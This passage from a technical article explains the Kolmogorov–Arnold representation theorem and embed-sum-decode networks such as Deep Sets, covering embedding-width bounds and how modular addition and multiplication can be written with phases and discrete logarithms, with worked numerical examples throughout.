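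Schmidt-Hieber removes these jumps by leaving gaps between the codes. He writes the inputs in binary, interleaves their digits, changes every 1 to a 2 and reads the result in base 3. For example, 1/2 is 0.10 in binary and 1/4 is 0.01. Interleaving gives 1001, which becomes 0.2002 in base 3, or about 0.691. No code contains the digit 1, so all the codes lie in the Cantor set, the set left after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on.

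In ordinary binary, the sequences 0111… and 1000… both stand for 1/2, but in the new code they stand for 1/3 and 2/3. Two codes can now be very close only if they begin with the same digits, in which case the inputs also begin with the same digits and are close. However, inputs just below and just above 1/2 can have distant codes, which makes the inner function discontinuous at 1/2.

The outer function now inherits some smoothness. Suppose that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most Q times the distance between the points x and y to the power β, with β no larger than 1 and distance measured by the largest change in any input. Schmidt-Hieber proves that

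|g(s) − g(t)| ≤ 2^β · Q · |s − t|^α, with α = β·log 2/(n·log 3),

for any two codes s and t, where n is the number of inputs. For a Lipschitz function of two inputs, β = 1 and α is about 0.32. A change of one millionth in the code can then change the output by up to 0.026Q. With ten inputs α falls to 0.063, and the same tiny change in the code can change the output by up to 0.84Q.

He also shows that the exponent cannot be improved for this code. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1/2) have codes 0 and 2/9, and as the 1/2 is halved repeatedly, the two codes approach each other at exactly the rate the formula allows. This happens even for the function that returns its inputs unchanged, which is infinitely differentiable. So g inherits the smoothness of f only up to the Lipschitz level.

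For β up to 1, approximating g takes about as many parameters as approximating f, even though a low exponent normally makes a function hard to approximate. This is because g only has to be correct on the Cantor set, which is much sparser than an interval and has a fractal dimension of log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The difficulty depends on the ratio of smoothness to dimension. For a Lipschitz f of two inputs this ratio is 1/2, and for g it is 0.32/0.63, which is also 1/2.

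### Why most of the layers would belong to the inner map

The code has infinitely many digits, but a network needs only the first K binary digits of each input, and the resulting error is at most 2Q·2^(−βK). The network can find the first digit by testing whether x is at least 1/2. The digit is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. To get the next digit, the network subtracts 1/2 if the digit is 1, doubles the result, and repeats the test. Starting from 0.625, the digits are 1, then 0 (from 0.25), then 1 (from 0.5), so 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. Each digit depends on the remainder from the previous step, so the procedure suits a deep network, in which successive layers extract successive digits.

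Schmidt-Hieber builds this from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has 2K + 3 hidden layers. With two inputs and K = 5, ten layers of eight units extract digits, two very small layers combine them into a single number, and a last hidden layer of 1,025 units computes g. If Q and the largest absolute value of f are both 1, the network's average error is at most 0.125. The bound applies to the average error rather than the largest because a ReLU unit's output cannot jump, which makes some digits wrong when a remainder is very close to 1/2.

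This is why he compares the theorem with a deep network in which most layers compute the inner map. In the example, however, most of the units are in the layer for the outer function, which has more than a thousand, while the other twelve hidden layers have 83 in total. The number of parameters grows like 2^(Kn), which is the best possible rate for general Lipschitz functions. By his count, Kurkova's network has at least m⁴ times as many weights as standard methods, which need roughly mⁿ for a comparable error.

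Only the last hidden layer's weights depend on f. Schmidt-Hieber connects this with pre-training, in which engineers take a network trained on one task and retrain only its output layer for another. He argues that the success of this method shows that the early layers of trained networks compute fairly generic functions. He also notes that the early layers still depend somewhat on the original task, and that retraining all the weights gives better results.

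The similarity is real, but it is weak evidence. Early layers could be generic because different tasks share useful features, such as edges in images, and these features do not resemble interleaved digits. Training is also unlikely to produce the construction. Even in the small example, the theorem allows weights as large as 20,480, which make the units switch almost abruptly. Schmidt-Hieber suggested using his network as a starting point for gradient descent and left the comparison with standard starting points to later work.

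### Disturbing the hidden layer

Poggio and Girosi asked for smoothness partly because a useful network has to withstand noise. Dzhenzher and Freedman had shown that the theorem still holds under certain distortions of the hidden layer if one chooses a new outer function for each distortion. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations*, Dzhenzher (2026) adds an unknown number between −C and C to each of the m inner sums and finds one outer function that works for all such shifts, although the representation is then only approximate.

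The construction places the addresses of the cells more than 2C apart and keeps the outer function constant within a distance C of each address, so a sum shifted by at most C still gives the right value. The inner functions are piecewise linear, and the construction is explicit. The same outer function works for every such shift, so the shifts can differ from one input to the next. The result therefore covers any bounded noise in the hidden sums.

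The error is at most

ω + (n/(m − n))·‖f‖,

where ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f and ω is the most that f can vary within a cell. Smaller cells reduce ω, but only more sums reduce the other term. This is the same bound as for a single round of the original proof. With two inputs, bringing the second term down to a tenth of ‖f‖ takes 22 sums. Further rounds of correction could need smaller cells, which the fixed inner functions here do not provide. Dzhenzher leaves open whether a better choice of inner functions could overcome this.

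One also has to know C in advance, and the inner functions need a wide range. They reach values of around 150,000 with two inputs, 22 sums, cells about 0.02 wide, shifts of up to 1 and a distance of 1 between neighbouring flat stretches of the outer function. A shift of 1 is tiny compared with such values, so the network withstands the noise mainly by making its signals very large. The result also doesn't cover noise in the inputs, which can push a point from one cell into another.

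### A representation for every function

In his note on misreadings, Ismailov also lists several papers that state the classical theorem for continuous functions on any bounded region, closed or not. This does not follow from the classical theorem, because a function such as 1/(x₁x₂x₃) is continuous inside the cube but grows without limit near some of its faces. (His own example, x₁x₂x₃, causes no trouble because it extends continuously to the closed cube.) The broader statement is still true, because it follows from his extension of the theorem to discontinuous functions.

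Ismailov (2020) proved that extension in *A three layer neural network can represent any multivariate function* by looking for possible conflicts. The four-corner argument against writing xy as a function of x plus a function of y relies on one such conflict. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) have weight +1 and the other two corners have weight −1, the weights cancel for each value of x and each value of y, so every such sum has a weighted total of zero.

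If a finite set of points had such cancelling weights for Kolmogorov's inner sums, the formula could represent only functions whose weighted total over those points is zero. No such set exists, because the formula represents every continuous function, and continuous functions can take any values at finitely many points. The conditions that the outer functions must meet to represent a target function therefore never conflict, however irregular the target is. Ismailov then uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to show that some outer functions meet all the conditions at once. The lemma gives no way to compute them, and he considers direct practical use doubtful. Ismayilova and Ismailov later reduced the outer functions to a single one, which can be continuous if f is continuous, and bounded if f is bounded.

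Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions*, combines this with the earlier work on distortions to show that any list of distortions that the theorem withstands for continuous targets is also harmless for discontinuous and unbounded ones. He presents this as a guarantee that networks modelled on the theorem are robust, even against deliberate attacks. This overstates the result, which again lets one choose a new outer function with full knowledge of the distortion, whereas a network under attack has to keep its existing output layer. The proof also gives no method for finding the new function.

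The extension also shows that the existence of a representation explains little. Suppose one network has learned to add two-digit numbers, and another has memorized a table of random answers for the same pairs. Both functions have exact Kolmogorov–Arnold representations with the same inner map. The theorem applies equally to the learned rule and the memorized table, and it doesn't explain why networks learn some functions more easily than others.

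A representation is informative about a function when it is so small or smooth that most functions have no representation like it. Schmidt-Hieber's network needs about a thousand outer units to approximate a general Lipschitz function of two inputs even roughly, whereas multiplying positive numbers takes only a logarithm, one sum and an exponential. A network that multiplied accurately with a handful of units would be using a property of multiplication, and researchers would have to look for that property in the inner and outer functions the network had learned.

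## How wide an embedding must be when inputs are summed

Some networks are designed to encode each input separately, add the codes and decode the sum, so there is no need to look for this form inside them. Mathematicians have worked out how many numbers the summed code must contain. Their theorems concern what such a network can compute with the best possible weights and, like the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, do not describe training.

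### Deep Sets

The best-known design of this kind is Deep Sets, which Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name. It handles data without a natural order, such as the points that a laser scanner records on an object's surface. A function of such data should be symmetric, meaning that its output stays the same when the inputs change places. Deep Sets guarantees this by computing

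f(x₁, …, x_M) = ψ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_M)),

where φ and ψ are MLPs. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, call this a sum-decomposition of f. Here φ is the embedding, ψ is the decoder, and the number of entries in φ(x) is the summed dimension.

Zaheer and colleagues trained the network to sum lists of at most ten digits and tested it on lists of up to 100. On the long lists, it was much more accurate than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. The design suits this task unusually well because each digit can serve as its own code, so the sum needs only one dimension.

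Deep Sets resembles the vector form of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, but it passes every input through the same φ and has no weights λ₁, …, λₙ, so it covers only symmetric functions. Its decoder ψ can also combine the entries in any continuous way, whereas the classical theorem treats each entry separately. Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) note in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* that this classical restriction makes 2n + 1 sums necessary. Fewer sums are enough when the decoder is not restricted in this way.

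### Recovering two inputs from two sums

For two real inputs x and y, take the code φ(x) = (x, x²), which also appears in the formula that writes xy with squares. Adding the codes gives s = x + y and q = x² + y². Since 2q − s² = (x − y)², the larger and smaller inputs are

(s + √(2q − s²))/2 and (s − √(2q − s²))/2.

For example, the inputs 0.2 and 0.6 give s = 0.8 and q = 0.4. Then 2q − s² is 0.16, its square root is 0.4, and the formulas return 0.6 and 0.2. The sums don't determine which input came first, but the order doesn't affect the value of a symmetric function, so the decoder can recover the pair and apply any symmetric f to it. The first formula alone gives the maximum.

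For M real inputs, the code (x, x², …, x^M) works in the same way. The M sums determine the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are the inputs, and the roots vary continuously with the coefficients. M summed dimensions are therefore enough for every continuous symmetric function of M real numbers. Zaheer and colleagues used M + 1 because they included x⁰, which equals 1 for every input, so its sum is just the number of inputs. Wagstaff and colleagues removed it and showed that M dimensions are also enough for sets with fewer than M elements.

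This embedding is the same for every f, like the inner map in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. It is a polynomial, so it is smooth, unlike the classical inner functions. This is possible because ψ can be any continuous function of the whole vector, including a very steep one. If x and y are both 0.5, then s = 1 and q = 0.5. Raising q by 0.0002 makes the decoder return 0.51 and 0.49, so the error in each input is 0.01, or 50 times the error in q. This ratio grows without limit as the error in q shrinks.

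### Why fewer dimensions are not enough

Wagstaff and colleagues proved that M dimensions are also necessary, using the maximum as their test case. Their argument, slightly adapted here to a fixed number of inputs between 0 and 1, starts with a network that computes the maximum exactly. If two sets of M inputs give the same sum of codes, the decoder gives the same output for both, so they have the same largest element. Replacing that element with 0 in both sets changes the two sums by the same amount, so the sums remain equal and the second-largest elements must also agree. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical. The sum therefore determines all M inputs, even though the network outputs only the largest.

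The lists with x₁ < x₂ < … < x_M fill an M-dimensional region, and by a theorem in topology, any continuous map from such a region into fewer dimensions sends two different points to the same place. With two inputs and one summed dimension, the sum must return to its starting value as the pair (x, y) moves around a closed loop, so it takes the same value at two different points on the loop.

If φ and ψ need not be continuous, a one-dimensional embedding is enough. Zaheer and colleagues number the possible elements 1, 2, 3, … and give element c the code 4⁻ᶜ. The set containing elements 1 and 3 has the sum 1/4 + 1/64, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the positions of the 1s show which elements it contains. They conjectured that exact sum-decompositions also exist for real-number sets of any size. The lower bound refutes this for continuous φ and ψ, since no fixed number of dimensions is enough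 for sets of every size.

In practice the base-4 code is useless for large collections. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of greyscale images of 256 × 256 pixels, of which there are 2 to the power 524,288. Most of these images would change the sum by far too little for any computer to register.

Approximation can be much cheaper than exact representation. The formula

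(1/a) · log(e^(ax₁) + … + e^(ax_M))

has one summed dimension and exceeds the maximum by at most (log M)/a. With ten inputs and a = 100, the error is at most 0.023.

However, some functions are hard even to approximate. One example is |x − y| for inputs between 0 and 1, with one summed dimension. Since φ is continuous, it takes the value halfway between φ(0) and φ(1) at some point z. Then φ(z) + φ(z) = φ(0) + φ(1), so the decoder gives the same output for (z, z) as for (0, 1). The correct outputs are 0 and 1, so the network's worst-case error is at least ½, which is no better than always outputting ½.

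This is essentially the two-input case of a theorem by Wagstaff and colleagues. For M inputs, their function is the largest input minus the second largest, plus the third largest, and so on. With M − 1 summed dimensions, no continuous φ and ψ can approximate this function with a smaller worst-case error than the best constant. With a second dimension, |x − y| can be computed exactly as √(2q − s²).

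### When each input is a vector

Encoding each coordinate of a point separately loses track of which values belong to the same point. The sets {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)} have the same values in each coordinate, so the power sums of each coordinate agree. Adding products of different coordinates to the code fixes this. For M vectors of D numbers each, the usual list of powers and products has (M + D)!/(M!·D!) − 1 entries, or about 138 billion for 20 vectors of 20 numbers.

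In *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, Zweig and Bruna (2022) constructed a symmetric function and proved that no Deep Sets network in their class approximates it well unless the network's summed dimension is exponentially large, at least about e^(c·min(D, √M))/M² for some constant c. Below that dimension, the mean squared error is at least a twelfth of the function's mean square, however large φ and ψ are.

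The proof expands the network's output in power sums. The coefficients of the terms that multiply two power sums form a matrix whose rank is at most the summed dimension L. The target function's matrix has much higher rank, and a low-rank matrix cannot approximate it closely. For single-number inputs, the matrix has only M/2 rows, so the bound grows linearly with M. For vectors, the number of mixed power sums grows exponentially, and so does the bound.

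The proof requires complex inputs and analytic activation functions, which equal a power series near every point. The exponential function is analytic, but ReLU is not. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* that even taking the real part of a complex number is not analytic.

They dropped this requirement and proved that M⁴D² summed dimensions are enough for an exact representation with real inputs and a continuous decoder. Their embedding computes many weighted sums of each vector's coordinates and takes the exponential of each sum. In the example above, the plain sum of coordinates separates the two sets, since it gives 0 and 2 for one set and 1 and 1 for the other. Wang and colleagues show how to choose polynomially many weighted sums so that any two different sets give different values for at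 least one of the sums.

Dym and Gortler (2022) reduced the number much further in *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning*, showing that 2n + 1 randomly chosen symmetric features from a suitable family can distinguish all the inputs in an n-dimensional domain. M vectors of D numbers have MD coordinates, so 2MD + 1 summed dimensions are enough. The formula matches the classical 2n + 1 because a typical map into that many dimensions has no collisions. Sved and colleagues proved a lower bound of D(M − 1), so the minimum is within a constant factor of MD.

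| Result for M vectors of D numbers | Summed dimension | For M = D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and products of coordinates, enough for approximation | (M + D)!/(M!·D!) − 1 | about 138 billion |
| Exponentials of weighted sums, enough for exact representation | M⁴D² | 64 million |
| Randomly chosen features, enough on a closed and bounded domain | 2MD + 1 | 801 |
| Lower bound, even for approximation | D(M − 1) | 380 |

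The exponential and polynomial results are compatible because they allow different decoders. A decoder that only has to be continuous can compute functions that an analytic one cannot, such as the square root of (x − y)² when x and y may be equal. The polynomial results also bound only the width of the sum, not the size of the decoder, which Wang and colleagues warn may be very complex. A narrow sum could therefore require a very large decoder, much as the classical theorem moves the complexity of f into its outer functions.

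The lower bound by Sved and colleagues also covers functions that are not symmetric. They confine each input to its own small region, so its position identifies it. A symmetric function can then behave like any function of labelled inputs, and the bound holds even if each input has its own embedding, chosen to suit the target. For n real inputs, the sum needs at least n − 1 dimensions. Giving each input its own entry in the vector takes n, so for functions in general, summing embeddings can save at most one dimension.

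### What the width of a trained embedding reveals

These numbers apply to whole classes of functions, and a particular function may need far fewer dimensions. The mean of any fixed number of inputs needs only one, and so does the product of positive numbers, if each number is encoded as its logarithm. A wide embedding does not show that the function is complicated. Park and colleagues gave each token 256 numbers, although two are enough for any continuous symmetric function of two real inputs, and Wagstaff and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions may make training easier. A narrow embedding is more informative, because some functions cannot be represented with so few dimensions.

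To test how much width networks use in practice, Wagstaff and colleagues trained Deep Sets networks to predict the median of a set of numbers. They varied the set size and the dimension of the summed embedding, and averaged 500 training runs for each combination. Increasing the dimension reduced the error up to a threshold, beyond which it made no difference. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs but stayed below it. Wagstaff and colleagues think the networks learned to estimate the median for the particular distributions in the training data, which takes less information than computing it exactly for any set.

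Even a wide embedding can lose information about the inputs when its outputs are summed. An embedding made of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of straight segments. Reshef and Dym (2025), in *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling*, recall a short argument that such an embedding always gives some different sets of inputs the same sum. If 0.2 and 0.4 lie on the same segment, then φ(0.2) + φ(0.4) = φ(0.3) + φ(0.3), whatever the width. The network cannot distinguish these pairs, although their maxima differ. Shorter segments reduce the resulting errors but do not eliminate them.

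Reshef and Dym prove that if the inputs always stay a minimum distance apart, a wide enough ReLU embedding avoids these collisions, and distances between the sums roughly reflect distances between the sets. The width their construction needs depends on how close the inputs can get. In 1,000 samples from a dataset of small molecules, the smallest distance between two points was always at least a tenth of the largest. Smooth embeddings can avoid collisions without a minimum distance, but they separate some sets very weakly, as the square root in the two-input decoder illustrates.

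The Deep Sets bounds are an even less reliable guide for transformers, because attention lets inputs interact before the network combines them. Zweig and Bruna show that their hard function needs only one summed dimension if the network encodes pairs of inputs instead of single inputs, and the encoding networks can have polynomial width.

Token embeddings also do not have to be continuous. A transformer looks up each token's vector in a table, so neighbouring numbers can have unrelated codes. If the tokens are the numbers from 0 to 99 and the code for a is 2ᵃ, a single sum identifies any unordered pair. For example, a sum of 40 can only be 2³ + 2⁵, so the pair is 3 and 5. This code is impractical because it needs about 100 binary digits of precision, but it shows that the lower bounds for real inputs do not apply to arithmetic on a finite set of numbers.

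## Arithmetic operations written as embed, sum and decode

Park and colleagues apply the vector form of the theorem to arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, where they can write down the embedding and the decoder explicitly. They write an operation on n inputs as Ψ(Σ(Φ(x₁, …, xₙ))), where Φ is the embedding, Σ the weighted sum and Ψ the outer function. They then work out which of these parts different operations share, because an engineer could copy a shared part from a network trained on one operation into a network for another.

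### Arithmetic on a clock

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2. Modulo 7, the numbers are 0 to 6, and 4 × 5 is 6, because 20 leaves a remainder of 6. Park and colleagues use the prime 97, so their networks have 97 number tokens, and each two-input operation has a table of 97² = 9,409 entries.

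An operation is commutative if swapping its inputs never changes the result. Addition and multiplication are commutative, but subtraction and division are not. Dividing by a number modulo a prime means multiplying by its inverse, the number that multiplies with it to give 1. Modulo 7, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 3, since 5 × 3 = 15 ≡ 1 (mod 7).

A set with an operation ∘ is a group if it meets three conditions. Brackets make no difference, so (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c). One element leaves every other unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, but under multiplication 0 must be left out because it has no inverse. An abelian group is one whose operation is commutative. The operation a ∘ b = a² + b² modulo 7 is commutative but does not give a group, because (1 ∘ 1) ∘ 2 is 1 and 1 ∘ (1 ∘ 2) is 5.

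A group is cyclic if it has an element, called a generator, that reaches all the others when repeatedly combined with itself. The number 1 generates the integers modulo 7 under addition. Under multiplication, 3 generates the nonzero integers modulo 7, because its powers are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, but 2 does not, because its powers are only 2, 4 and 1. A cyclic group with q elements works like a clock with q positions, and every finite abelian group is a direct product of cyclic groups.

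### Modular addition as adding phases

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, x has the angle, or phase, 360°·x/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their phases, and dropping a full turn is equivalent to taking the remainder modulo p. Modulo 7, the phase of 4 is 205.7° and that of 5 is 257.1°. Their sum, rounded only after adding, is 462.9°. Removing a full turn leaves 102.9°, the phase of 2.

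Park and colleagues write the point on the circle as a complex number, ρ(x) = exp(2πix/p), and use its logarithm as the embedding, φ(x) = log ρ(x) = 2πix/p. The outer function removes whole turns and converts the remaining phase back into a number.

The same φ and ψ work however many numbers one adds, whereas symmetric functions of n real numbers generally need n summed dimensions. Park and colleagues prove that every finite abelian group has an embedding of this kind. If the group is a combination of m clocks, φ records one phase for each clock. They count this as 2m dimensions because they write each phase as a complex number, which consists of two real numbers, although a phase can be given by one.

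The comparison with networks depends on whether the embedding is a phase or a point on the circle. Phases lie on a straight line, and adding them is an ordinary sum, but one has to multiply points on the circle as complex numbers to add their phases. In the paper, φ is the phase, so the formula's embedding is a line, yet Park and colleagues compare it with circular embeddings in their trained networks. Park (2024) moved the logarithm from Φ to Σ in slides for a November talk, *Understanding and acceleration of grokking phenomena in learning arithmetic operations*. This makes the embedding a circle, but the middle step is no longer an ordinary sum.

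Adding two points on the circle as ordinary vectors gives a vector that points along the line halfway between them. If p is odd, the two points never cancel, and a decoder can double the vector's angle to get the correct phase. This is a sum followed by a decoder, but doubling the angle works only for two inputs.

Consecutive numbers can also sit k positions apart on the circle, for any k from 1 to p − 1. With p = 7 and k = 3, the numbers 4 and 5 sit at positions 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The decoder then has to undo the multiplication by 3, which modulo 7 means multiplying by 5. The result is 30, or 2 modulo 7, which matches 4 + 5 = 9. The paper's formula divides by k instead, which gives 6/3 = 2 here but often gives a fraction.

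Even when the same embedding works for any number of inputs, the network may have to grow as inputs are added. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer that combine k group elements, using a polynomial of degree k as the activation function. For addition modulo 97, their construction takes 288 hidden units for two inputs and 270,336 for ten, and they show that the width of such networks must in general grow exponentially with k. A deeper network can avoid this exponential width by combining the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only about log₂ k layers.

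The growth also depends on the activation function. A ReLU network can embed each number on a line and compute the ordinary sum of ten inputs, which lies between 0 and 960. One hidden layer of 960 units, each switching on at a different whole number, can then compute any function of that sum, including its remainder modulo 97.

Marchetti and colleagues also cover groups in which order matters. For example, rotating an equilateral triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. Phases add up to the same total in either order, so they cannot represent such a group faithfully, and some of its elements need matrices instead. Park and colleagues' embedding therefore does not extend to these groups.

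### Modular multiplication and discrete logarithms

Multiplying positive real numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and the same idea works modulo a prime. Every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm to base 3:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm of x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The numbers 4 and 5 can be multiplied modulo 7 by adding their base-3 logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. Since 3⁶ ≡ 1, exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3. The product is 3³ = 27 ≡ 6, which agrees with 4 × 5 = 20 ≡ 6. The embedding gives each nonzero number a phase of 360° times its logarithm divided by 6. The outer function converts the summed phase back into an exponent and raises 3 to that power.

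The exponents repeat every p − 1 steps, but Park and colleagues' multiplication formula divides by p. With p = 7, this turns the exponent 9 into 2 and gives 3² ≡ 2 (mod 7) instead of 6. Dividing by p − 1 corrects the example, and the error does not affect their theorem about cyclic groups. In his slides, Park correctly describes multiplication modulo 97 as a clock with 96 positions, with 14 as a generator.

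Zero has no discrete logarithm, so it needs separate treatment. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives all the weights of an MLP that multiplies modulo p, using waves in the discrete logarithm that repeat every p − 1 steps. One hidden unit responds only when an input is zero, and it makes zero the highest-scoring answer.

Discrete logarithms look irregular, since they run 0, 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 as x goes from 1 to 6. This costs nothing in a network that looks up each token's vector in a table. If one relabels the tokens by their logarithms, the multiplication table modulo 7 becomes the addition table modulo 6. An MLP that receives the numbers themselves has to compute the logarithms first. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) reports that an MLP without an embedding layer learned modular addition but failed completely on multiplication.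 (The paper also describes every number except 1 as a generator under multiplication, which is wrong for 2 modulo 7.)

One can also build the right order into the inputs. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes networks with one hidden layer that learned arithmetic modulo 61. In some runs, the first number's input code was random, and each later number's code was a shifted copy of the one before. These networks learned addition much faster, and learned multiplication much faster too when the shifts followed the order of the discrete logarithms. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 had arrived at this order by itself.

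Park and colleagues give another representation of multiplication that uses two smaller clocks. It splits each exponent into a quotient and a remainder and carries from the remainder to the quotient, just as column addition carries from units to tens. So even for a single operation, group theory does not determine how many phases an embedding should contain.

### Which parts operations should share

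Park and colleagues prove a weaker result for commutative operations that do not form a group. Any commutative operation on a finite set of real numbers can be represented with three numbers per input and equal weights. They join the known values with straight lines to get a continuous symmetric function, then apply the theorem behind Deep Sets. The embedding is (1, x, x²), although Wagstaff and colleagues showed that the constant first entry is unnecessary.

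Subtraction and division are not commutative, but each undoes an abelian operation. Park and colleagues call them anti-abelian and show that they can use the embedding and outer function of the original operation, with a minus sign in the sum:

x₁ − x₂ = ψ₊(φ₊(x₁) − φ₊(x₂)).

Division uses the same functions as multiplication, but the logarithms are subtracted instead of added. To divide 6 by 5 modulo 7, we compute 3 − 5 = −2, which is 4 modulo 6. The answer is 3⁴ = 81 ≡ 4 (mod 7), which we can check by multiplying 4 × 5 = 20 ≡ 6 (mod 7).

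These formulas give a pattern of shared parts:

| Pair of operations | Embedding Φ | Sum Σ | Outer function Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | Different | Same, weights 1 and 1 | Different |
| Subtraction and division | Different | Same, weights 1 and −1 | Different |
| Addition and subtraction | Same | Different sign | Same |
| Multiplication and division | Same | Different sign | Same |
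| Adding two numbers and adding three | Same | Same rule, one more input | Same |
| Multiplying two numbers and multiplying three | Same | Same rule, one more input | Same |
| Addition and division | Different | Different sign | Different |

Park and colleagues base their transfer experiments on the shared sums and embeddings. Some of the other operations in those experiments share more with addition than the paper's general result for commutative operations implies. For (x₁ + x₂)², only the decoder Ψ has to change, so that it squares the result it gives for addition. For x₁² + x₂², only the embedding Φ has to change, so that each x gets the embedding that addition gives to x².

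### A lookup table is also a representation

With 97 tokens, every operation on two inputs has a representation, and no theorem is needed to find one. Use each token's own number as its embedding, with weights 1 and 97:

s = x₁ + 97x₂.

Each pair gives a different whole number between 0 and 9,408. For example, 1,000 = 30 + 97·10 can only come from x₁ = 30 and x₂ = 10. A lookup table with 9,409 entries then gives the output. This works equally well for addition, multiplication and a table of random answers. Schmidt-Hieber similarly packs real numbers into a single code by interleaving their digits.

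A lookup table can still work when the weights must be equal, as in the result for commutative operations. Suppose each token x has the code 194x + (x² mod 97). The codes of 3 and 5 are 591 and 995, and their sum is 1,586 = 194·8 + 34. The decoder can recover that the inputs add up to 8 and their squares to 34 modulo 97, which identifies the pair as 3 and 5. This is a finite version of the embedding (x, x²), packed into one number. It works for every commutative operation, with one table entry for each of the 4,753 unordered pairs.

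The existence of a representation therefore explains nothing about a particular operation. What sets modular addition apart is that its decoder can be much simpler:

| Operation modulo 97 | Embedding of x | Entries in the decoder's table |
|---|---|---|
| Any operation | x, with weights 1 and 97 | 9,409 |
| Any commutative operation | 194x + (x² mod 97) | 4,753 |
| Addition | Phase 360°·x/97 | 97 |
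| Multiplication without zero | Phase 360° times the logarithm of x, divided by 96 | 96 |

An operation is easier to learn from examples when its decoder is small. Suppose the embedding is fixed and 5,000 of the 9,409 pairs are available for training. With the code x₁ + 97x₂, these pairs fill 5,000 entries of the decoder's table and give no information about the other 4,409. With phases, each of the 97 possible results of addition appears in about 50 training pairs, so the table is almost certainly complete and gives the right answer for every unseen pair. A network does not start with this advantage because it must also learn the embedding during training.

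The same problem arises in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network follows a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables and check whether changing each value has the effect it would have in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also found perfect matches for language models with random weights, on a task of identifying which person a sentence refers to. Restricting the maps, for example to linear ones, avoids this problem. A claim that a network embeds, sums and decodes needs similar limits on the embedding and the decoder.

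The classical theorem does not predict the pattern of shared parts either. With its universal inner map, addition and multiplication could share both Φ and Σ and differ only in Ψ. Park and colleagues' three-number embedding is likewise the same for every commutative operation. The separate embeddings for addition and multiplication come from group theory, which also explains why each works for any number of inputs. The reason to expect them in a network is that they allow a small decoder, and the classical theorem does not cover decoder size.

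### A form that only some operations have

Doshi and colleagues propose a condition that does distinguish between operations. Their hypothesis is that standard networks generalize perfectly on operations of the form

h(g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂)) modulo p,

where g₁, g₂ and h are functions on the numbers 0 to p − 1. The sum inside h has to wrap around. Otherwise g₂(x₂) = 97x₂ would again pack both inputs into one number, and every operation would have this form. With p = 97, the tables for g₁, g₂ and h have 291 entries in total, while an arbitrary operation has 9,409, so very few operations qualify. Doshi and colleagues count multiplication among them, but that requires a sum that wraps at p − 1 and separate treatment of zero.

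They tested the hypothesis with MLPs that had one hidden layer of 5,000 units, training on half of all pairs. The networks fitted their training pairs perfectly in every case, but a small change to the operation often destroyed their accuracy on the other pairs:

| Operation modulo 97 | Test accuracy | Changed operation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x₁ + x₂²)³ | 100% | (4x₁ + x₂²)³ + x₁x₂ | 2.27% |
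| (2x₁ + 3x₂)⁴ | 100% | (2x₁ + 3x₂)⁴ − x₁² | 3.93% |
| (5x₁³ + 2x₂⁴)² | 100% | (5x₁³ + 2x₂⁴)² − x₂ | 72.32% |

The last result shows that the boundary is not always sharp, although the same change modulo 23 reduced accuracy to 2.64%. Doshi and colleagues have not proved the hypothesis. All six operations can be represented with lookup tables, so knowing that a representation exists could not have helped anyone predict these differences.

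Park and colleagues' results include a similar case, x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² modulo 97. It is commutative, so their three-number embedding applies, but it does not have the form h(g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂)). Any two values of x₁ give different outputs for some x₂, so g₁ would have to take all 97 values. Every x₂ would then produce the same outputs, each the same number of times. But the output 25 appears twice when x₂ = 0, for x₁ = 5 and x₁ = 92, and only once when x₂ = 1, for x₁ = 48.

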